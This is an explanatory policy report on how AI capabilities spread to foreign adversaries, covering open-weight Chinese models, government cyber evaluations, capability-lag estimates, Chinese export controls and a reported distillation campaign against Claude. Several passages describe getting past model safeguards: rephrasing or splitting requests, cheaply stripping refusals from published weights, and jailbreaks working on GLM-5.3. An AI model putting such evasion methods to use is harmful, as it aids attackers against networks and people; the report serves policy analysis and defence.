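# National security and democratic risks from the spread of AI to foreign adversaries

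## What AI proliferation is and which states it concerns

AI proliferation is the spread of artificial intelligence capabilities to people, companies and governments that did not develop them or could not previously use them. The word "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it usually refers to nuclear weapons, though an AI model, unlike a warhead, is a file that its holder can copy. Governments worry about AI proliferation mostly when the capability reaches a hostile state or a group it supports. Much of the recent record concerns the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also possible recipients. Many democracies depend on models from abroad.

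Writers define AI proliferation differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic risk, uses the term for a situation in which many actors, including terrorists and "rogue states", have access to powerful AI with both civilian and harmful uses. Some of those models could also help with AI research, in which case proliferation increases the number of actors who can build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) and makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses it more narrowly for a technical shift from a few enormous, visible data centres towards models that are small, easy to hide and improve, and free to download. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies it to the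 spread of Chinese models to the rest of the world. Proliferation therefore covers both American capabilities reaching China and Chinese models reaching other countries, including other adversaries of the United States.

### How a capability travels

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the program a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the program makes a mistake. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage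 refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model.

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called parameters. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it and a suitable server can run the model without repeating the expensive training.

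Developers can give people access to AI models in two ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The provider can watch what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, and that outsiders can use them without being monitored.

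The choice also affects safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Users can sometimes get past them on a hosted model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. On an open-weight model, they can also remove the safeguards, because they control the weights and the surrounding software.

A hosted model's capabilities can still spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it requires a teacher that already exists.

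A capability can also spread without any transfer, because training methods improve and reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect: more actors can reproduce a model that was once beyond their means. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 7 in two years (2 to the power 24/8.4), with a range of about 4 to 23 across the interval. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a fourfold reduction would matter to a government that has some chips and is willing to wait.

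### Having a capability, using it and doing harm

A government that downloads an open-weight model gains a capability. It uses that capability if its intelligence service has the model write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Harm follows only if someone falls for an email and the intruders find something worth taking.

Arguments about proliferation often move from capability to harm, although capability, use and harm each require a different kind of evidence. Testers can measure a model's capability before anyone misuses it. Providers' logs and investigators' work can reveal use, which is much harder to see when the model runs on private machines. Establishing harm requires a victim and some reason to think that the AI made a difference. Bengio and colleagues call this difference marginal risk, meaning how much a model's release adds to the risk that existing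 models and other technologies already pose.

Remler's introduction has an example of the slide. He writes that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure", in a sentence that cites a press release from two senators about AI-enabled Chinese hackers and a US government evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation is evidence of what the models can do. The press release is about use, but hackers in China can use American models as easily as Chinese ones, so its subject alone does not establish that they used a Chinese system.

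The distinction also matters for policy because a government can intervene at any of the three points. It can limit the capability by withholding chips or weights. If that has already failed, Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest measures such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders, so that someone who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still cannot get the materials.

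### Which governments count as adversaries

US law defines a "foreign adversary" as a foreign government or person that the Secretary of Commerce determines has acted, over a long period or in serious instances, in ways significantly adverse to US national security or the safety of Americans. As of August 2026, the list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries* has six entries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Maduro entry is somewhat outdated, since he was under arrest by March 2026 and US intelligence agencies were by then describing Venezuela's government as willing to cooperate.

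The designation applies only to one executive order and the rules made under it, which cover transactions in information and communications technology and services. The Secretary can revise the list at any time without notice or public comment. The Justice Department keeps a separate list for transfers of sensitive personal data, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern*. That list names Venezuela as a country instead of Maduro, and it adds a second test for listing, a significant risk that the government would exploit such data. Being on either list does not by itself determine whether a country may buy a particular chip.

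Other countries would draw up different lists. Most European governments regard Russia as their greatest adversary. Remler describes Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western models, trained on data full of Western political values, could subtly influence their users.

How the listed governments use AI is separate from why they are on the list. The American intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March 2026, covers AI in about a page. Nearly all the specifics concern China, which the agencies call the most capable competitor. They write that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, and that it is driving adoption at home and abroad through its large pool of talent, its datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. It is also trying to depend less on the United States for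 chips and AI. The agencies add that AI has influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but they don't name the armies involved.

They describe serious threats from the other governments but attribute no particular use of AI to them. Russia conducts cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. Iran's hackers have succeeded against poorly defended targets but struggled to respond to Israeli cyberattacks in the twelve-day war of 2025. North Korea places IT workers with false credentials in foreign companies. It also takes at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, and this money pays for weapons. They mention Cuba mainly in connection with migration and its ties to Moscow.

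This silence does not mean that Russia, Iran and North Korea do without AI, since the assessment is a short public document that covers everything from fentanyl to satellites. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited. If so, this is proliferation from one adversary to another, with no American company involved. The agencies judge, however, that the four main adversaries cooperate selectively and mostly in pairs, and that talk of "adversary alignment" overstates the depth of their cooperation.

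### The lead and the threshold

One can judge how worrying a rival's AI is in relative or absolute terms. The relative view is based on how far the rival's best systems trail one's own. The U.S. Intelligence Community reasons this way when it writes of "first-mover advantage" and of China's plan to displace the United States. The absolute view is based on what the rival's systems can do, however far behind they are.

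Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, argues for the absolute view. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better at it. He argues that talk of a race distracts from which dangerous thresholds Chinese models have already crossed. In his view, it also distorts policy, because officials grow complacent when the American lead widens and defeatist when it narrows. Most of his recommendations therefore concern measurement. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 it had published three, all weeks or months late.

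An example shows how the two views fit together. Suppose that attacking a type of power-grid software takes a certain level of skill, that an American model first reaches this level in January, and that Chinese models are eight months behind. China then has the capability in September. A longer lead would delay the danger without removing it, which is Remler's point. But the grid's operators can also use those eight months to find and repair flaws with the better model, and if they use the time well, there will be fewer flaws left to attack in September. The absolute view alone leaves out this benefit of the lead, the size of which depends on whether anyone uses the time.

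A lead in AI probably matters most where two sides' systems compete directly, as in combat or in attack and defence on well-run networks. It matters much less when a government uses AI to read its own citizens' messages. The government needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and a better American model does not protect those citizens.

Remler's approach has two difficulties. First, a Chinese model over some threshold adds little danger if an adversary could already get the same capability from a substitute, which is again the question of marginal risk. Second, besides the autonomous cyber campaign, he lists suppressing dissent at scale and locking developing countries into Chinese infrastructure. These depend on police forces, prices and contracts at least as much as on what a model can do, so a test of the model would not detect them. Neither difficulty is a reason to return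 to counting months of lead, and in practice people use both measures. A speaker in Stanford FSI's panel discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* estimated that the American lead might be closer to 18 months without distillation and called that time important, but added that the absolute capability a rival gets from distillation also matters.

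### Vulnerabilities that are not military

A foreign power can damage a country without physically attacking it. Bengio and colleagues use the term collective autonomy for a group's ability to form its own beliefs and goals, and to act on them, without outsiders improperly steering it. Democracy depends on something like this, because voters need to be able to find out roughly what is true and to argue about it with people who are who they appear to be. A foreign state that floods public debate with fake citizens attacks that ability, even if every ballot is counted correctly. It may gain as much from making people doubt genuine evidence as from getting them to believe a fake. As of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged such manipulation to be documented but not yet widespread.

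Foreign governments can use AI to watch exiles and critics who live abroad. AI can also threaten civil liberties at home, because a government that feels threatened may expand its own surveillance, and the tools that help officials make sense of large amounts of data can also be used for social control. Democratic accountability can suffer when officials come to rely on systems they are unable to check, since voters cannot hold a minister to account for a decision the minister cannot explain. The U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment gives these risks little coverage. It has chapters on military, space, cyber and weapons threats but none on foreign influence, and it lists Russian disinformation among "gray zone" tools, meaning hostile acts short of war.

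### What practitioners fear most

People who work in national security rank one threat to democracy, automated disinformation, near the top of the threats from AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years there. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent included adversarial misuse, for which the questionnaire gave AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons as examples. Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation came second with 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI tied at 39 percent. In a separate question about proposed limits on AI, a ban on its use in mass surveillance drew the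 least support, at 52 percent.

The way the institute recruited respondents limits what these figures can show. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each $150. All were based in the United States. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, people who already think AI is an important policy issue were probably more likely to accept. The Future of Life Institute, the project's partner and funder, has also taken a position in the debate by hosting a public statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A larger sample recruited in the same way would lean in the same direction, although the survey's foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias.

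The ranking is still a useful record of what experienced American officials worry about, but it shows less clearly which adversaries or weapons worry them. "Adversarial misuse" covers a Chinese intelligence service, a ransomware gang and a lone terrorist with a laboratory, and an option that broad was likely to rank first.

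## Published model weights and how far they lag the frontier

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way for its capabilities to reach a foreign adversary. An Iranian intelligence officer can then download the same files as anyone else, without stealing anything or evading a licence requirement. As Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so capabilities can spread this way from China to Russia, Iran or a criminal gang without passing through the United States.

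### After the download

Developers usually publish weights on a public repository such as Hugging Face, an American website. Users can run the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples to improve it at a particular job. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training because the model already has most of the skills required. The user can then rename the new weights and publish them.

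Published weights include the model's trained refusals but not the provider's filters or account checks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse these refusals easily. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

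According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model as soon as its weights are published, because nobody can recall them. A safer version released later reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker can keep the old one.

When Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards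 between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and designed the test, but government testers had already found that the safeguards on two earlier Chinese models did not stop them from helping to build attacks.

### What it takes to run a very large model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each, which loses some accuracy, reduces that to 1,400. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 chips uncompressed or 10 compressed. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the uncompressed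 weights need three servers and the compressed weights need two. If a chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price, since rents vary a lot), three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month.

Smaller models can be nearly as good. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts both Zhipu models in the 744-billion-parameter class. A single eight-chip server can hold either one at one byte per parameter, for about $17,000 a month at the same assumed price. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and the considerably stronger GLM-5.3 in August, so anyone with a server for the first could run the second two months later without buying more hardware. Both use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is used for each piece of text. This saves computing time, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

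These sums are trivial for an intelligence service and affordable for a successful ransomware gang. Most users of open models don't need their own server, because cloud companies host the popular models and charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Using the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Other hosts may charge more or less. An attacker who wants secrecy still needs a private machine, because cloud hosts can see the traffic.

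Hardware limits how many copies of a model a government can run more than whether it can run the model at all. One set of chips can answer many requests at once, but a government that wants thousands of copies of Kimi K3 probing foreign networks continuously needs far more than three servers. China has enough servers to do this. For North Korea or Iran, chips are probably harder to get than the weights, since the weights are free and the chips are subject to export controls.

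### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the model together. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

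The first test concerned exploits, pieces of code that turn a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Progressively harder steps include crashing the program, reading and writing its memory at will, and hijacking the order in which it executes instructions. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. Zero successes in 41 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 percent,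 well below the most capable models' rate of about half.

For the second test, the institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this result that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended networks is no longer limited to a small set of closed models.

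The network was easier to attack than most real networks. It had no active defenders or defensive software, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had included a route for an attacker to find. The models also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to get. The institutes call their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide.

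They also tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure everything the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For an attacker with an ordinary account, Kimi K3 would therefore look considerably better compared with what the safeguarded American models let through than it does in these results.

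### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Three weeks later Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, and the gap looked much smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an unnamed American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits "at a level comparable to Mythos Preview". The committee concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

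Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was cautious because it worried less about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into small attack components and chaining these into a complete attack.

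The committee's claim comes from Anthropic, whose own wording is a little weaker. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building end-to-end exploits autonomously, but both models could have such capabilities without being equally good. Abdullahi (2026) used "nears" in the headline of a trade-press report, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. The committee adds that NIST identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI did describe it that way on 17 September, but a ranking among open models does not by itself show that GLM-5.3 matches a closed one.

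GLM-5.3 is also better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, according to Zhipu's own figures. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks in the four extra hours, compared with 66 for Mythos 5, so it also ran out of solvable tasks sooner.

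In October the security firm Irregular published tests on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. Together, the results support the committee on the main point. An ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release in April was available for download within about half a year, in a somewhat weaker form and with safeguards that barely worked. The results don't show that Chinese developers had caught up with the best American models, which had improved in the meantime.

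### Why estimates of the lag differ

Testers usually estimate an open model's capability lag by finding the earliest closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two release dates. Estimates for mid-2026 range from about four months to more than seven.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What was compared | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
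| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capabilities | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
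| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

How far open models lag the frontier depends heavily on the task. In its July evaluation, CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber work than overall. UK AISI found it closer on short tasks than on the long network attack, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI's headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the long attack. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

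The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, so it shows no lag there. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 percent on the same test, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, which puts the three leading models within one point of each other. Scores that close do little to show which model is best. Some writers give the gap in performance rather than time. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put it at about 15 percent in March 2026, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising.

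The date of measurement matters because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. If open models improve along the ordinary trend, four to seven months behind, they should need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which would be between March and June 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. If Fasano and colleagues are right, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in four months, counting from April to its announcement in August, or in about five, counting to Anthropic's report. Distillation from American models may partly explain this, and the House committee thinks it accounts for much of China's apparent progress.

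A four-month lag leaves very little time for repairs at a hospital or water company that replaces its software every few years. Planning around the longest published estimate of the lag would be a mistake, because an attacker needs only one open model that is good enough at one dangerous task.

### Why China gives its models away

American companies such as Meta pioneered open weights, and Chinese companies adopted them under pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers scrambled to respond to both events and how open-weight models soon became central to their work. Open weights make commercial sense for a company that is behind, little known abroad and short of chips, because it can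 win foreign users by letting them run its model on their own machines.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open weights. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares the strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei: China gives away the weights, sells the cloud services and other products around them, and profits from the resulting dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have written of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The strategy is also diplomatic. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, President Xi Jinping offered AI cooperation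 to Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation.

This evidence shows that Beijing approves of open release and hopes to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that officials planned the strategy from the start, because a struggling company would have had good reason to publish its weights without government instruction. The motive affects how long free releases are likely to last. Companies that publish weights to win customers may stop once they have enough customers, but if the government wants other countries to depend on Chinese models, it may keep supporting free releases at a loss, unless the models become too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

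### Signs that Beijing may close the door

Chinese officials seem to have come to share that worry by the summer of 2026. On 17 July Xi urged a conference audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about the pace of AI. On 8 July Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools (Gradient Flow, *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*) to a ban on public release (CNAS, 2026), and officials had not yet decided on any of them.

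On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of controlled exports. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. Other technologies would be restricted, so companies could still export them if they complied with the rules. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the top-ranked general models as a main target. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes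 AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On a plain reading, the draft would cover a successor to GLM-5.3. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country.

The proposals cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempt access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could therefore still pay to use a Chinese model even if they were no longer allowed to have its weights. Chinese companies would keep their foreign income and their control over how customers used the model. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, CNAS calls the draft a sign of a potential shift away from China's long embrace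 of open weights. "Potential" seems right, because much depends on whether the ministries treat posting weights on a public website as an export and on how many licences they grant.

If Beijing does stop the publication of model weights, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups would lose a free supply of new models, although China could still share weights privately with governments it favours. Every model already published would remain available. Countries that adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington might lose the most.

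### The case for openness

That wish for independence is one of the better arguments for open weights, and events in 2026 strengthened it. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge against this happening again. If a hospital runs a model on its own server, the provider can't withdraw it or see the patient data it processes. The market for hosted models is also concentrated, with three providers accounting for about 88 percent of American companies' API use, according to the World Economic Forum article *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works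 for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models.

Open weights also help researchers, since some experiments on how a model works internally require them, and UK AISI says that part of its own safety research depends on them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, cites open-source software as a precedent. Such software now supports most of the internet and many US military systems, though many people in the 1980s thought that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open models also allow small companies to compete without paying a rival for every request. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

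Brookings also maintains that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is true in the sense that outsiders can inspect an open model for weaknesses and its users can keep their data on their own computers. But the comparison with open-source software does not hold for misuse. When programmers fix a flaw in a web server, the people who run it have a strong reason to install the new version, because the old one puts them at risk. An old copy of a model without working safeguards endangers other people, and the person holding it may want it for that reason.

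The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily, and it argues that the restrictions on Mythos did not contain its capabilities for long. GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this view. It is also evidence that publishing weights widens access further, since attackers without Zhipu's engineers or budget could use the model as soon as the weights were out.

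The two camps are closer than the public argument suggests. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says his company has never advocated a ban on open weights. Most published models lack such capabilities. The camps disagree mainly about whether developers of the few models that can do serious damage should withhold the weights, given that a rival may publish something similar a few months later.

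## Copying models through their answers, and stealing them

A developer can keep a model's weights private, but rivals can still train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is uncontroversial when a company uses it to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. The dispute is about competitors who secretly distill another company's model through accounts opened under false names. Rivals can also obtain the weights, or the research behind them, through theft by an intruder or an employee.

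### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of programming problems, or has a stronger model, the teacher, write some. The useful problems are ones the student often fails but the teacher can solve. The developer sends these to the teacher, usually several times each, and stores the answers. It then runs the code in each answer and discards whatever fails, along with duplicates and refusals. This filtering can make the training set better than the teacher's average answer, because a teacher that solves a problem one time in three will usually produce a correct solution within a few attempts. The developer then trains the student on the problems and the remaining answers.

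A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) the student's. Training reduces a number called the loss, which at each position in the text is

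classic loss = − Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and the teacher gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. If the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over other words, the loss is 1.13. It would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities before calculating the loss, so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more.

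Hosted models usually return only text, or text with the probabilities of a handful of tokens. An outsider therefore has to use a simpler loss, in which y is the token that the teacher actually wrote:

next-word loss = − log q(y).

If the teacher wrote "food", the loss is 0.69, and training makes "food" more likely. The student can't learn from that one answer that "water" was half as likely as "food" and "milk" a sixth as likely. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, the average next-word loss approaches the classic loss, so text can in principle carry the same information, but the distiller needs far more text. Anyone distilling from an open-weight model avoids this problem because they can see all the probabilities.

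With either loss, the student learns only what the prompts bring out, so a student trained on a teacher's code repairs learns little of the teacher's ability in chemistry. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) stresses that the student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or the design that makes the teacher cheap to run. The student may not receive the teacher's safeguards either, since a training set of coding answers contains few refusals.

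Some distillers use the teacher to score the student's own answers, rather than training the student to imitate the teacher's. Training then rewards the student for high scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it can teach the student to produce answers that the teacher never wrote.

### What the companies detected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could make in a few weeks. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had about 150,000, or less than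 1 percent.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the companies' distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because their prompts were repetitive. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which is harmless by itself, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic then used shared payment methods and technical data attached to the requests to trace the campaigns to the companies and, at DeepSeek, to particular researchers.

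Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers. Others asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces step-by-step training material, though not necessarily the reasoning Claude actually used. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

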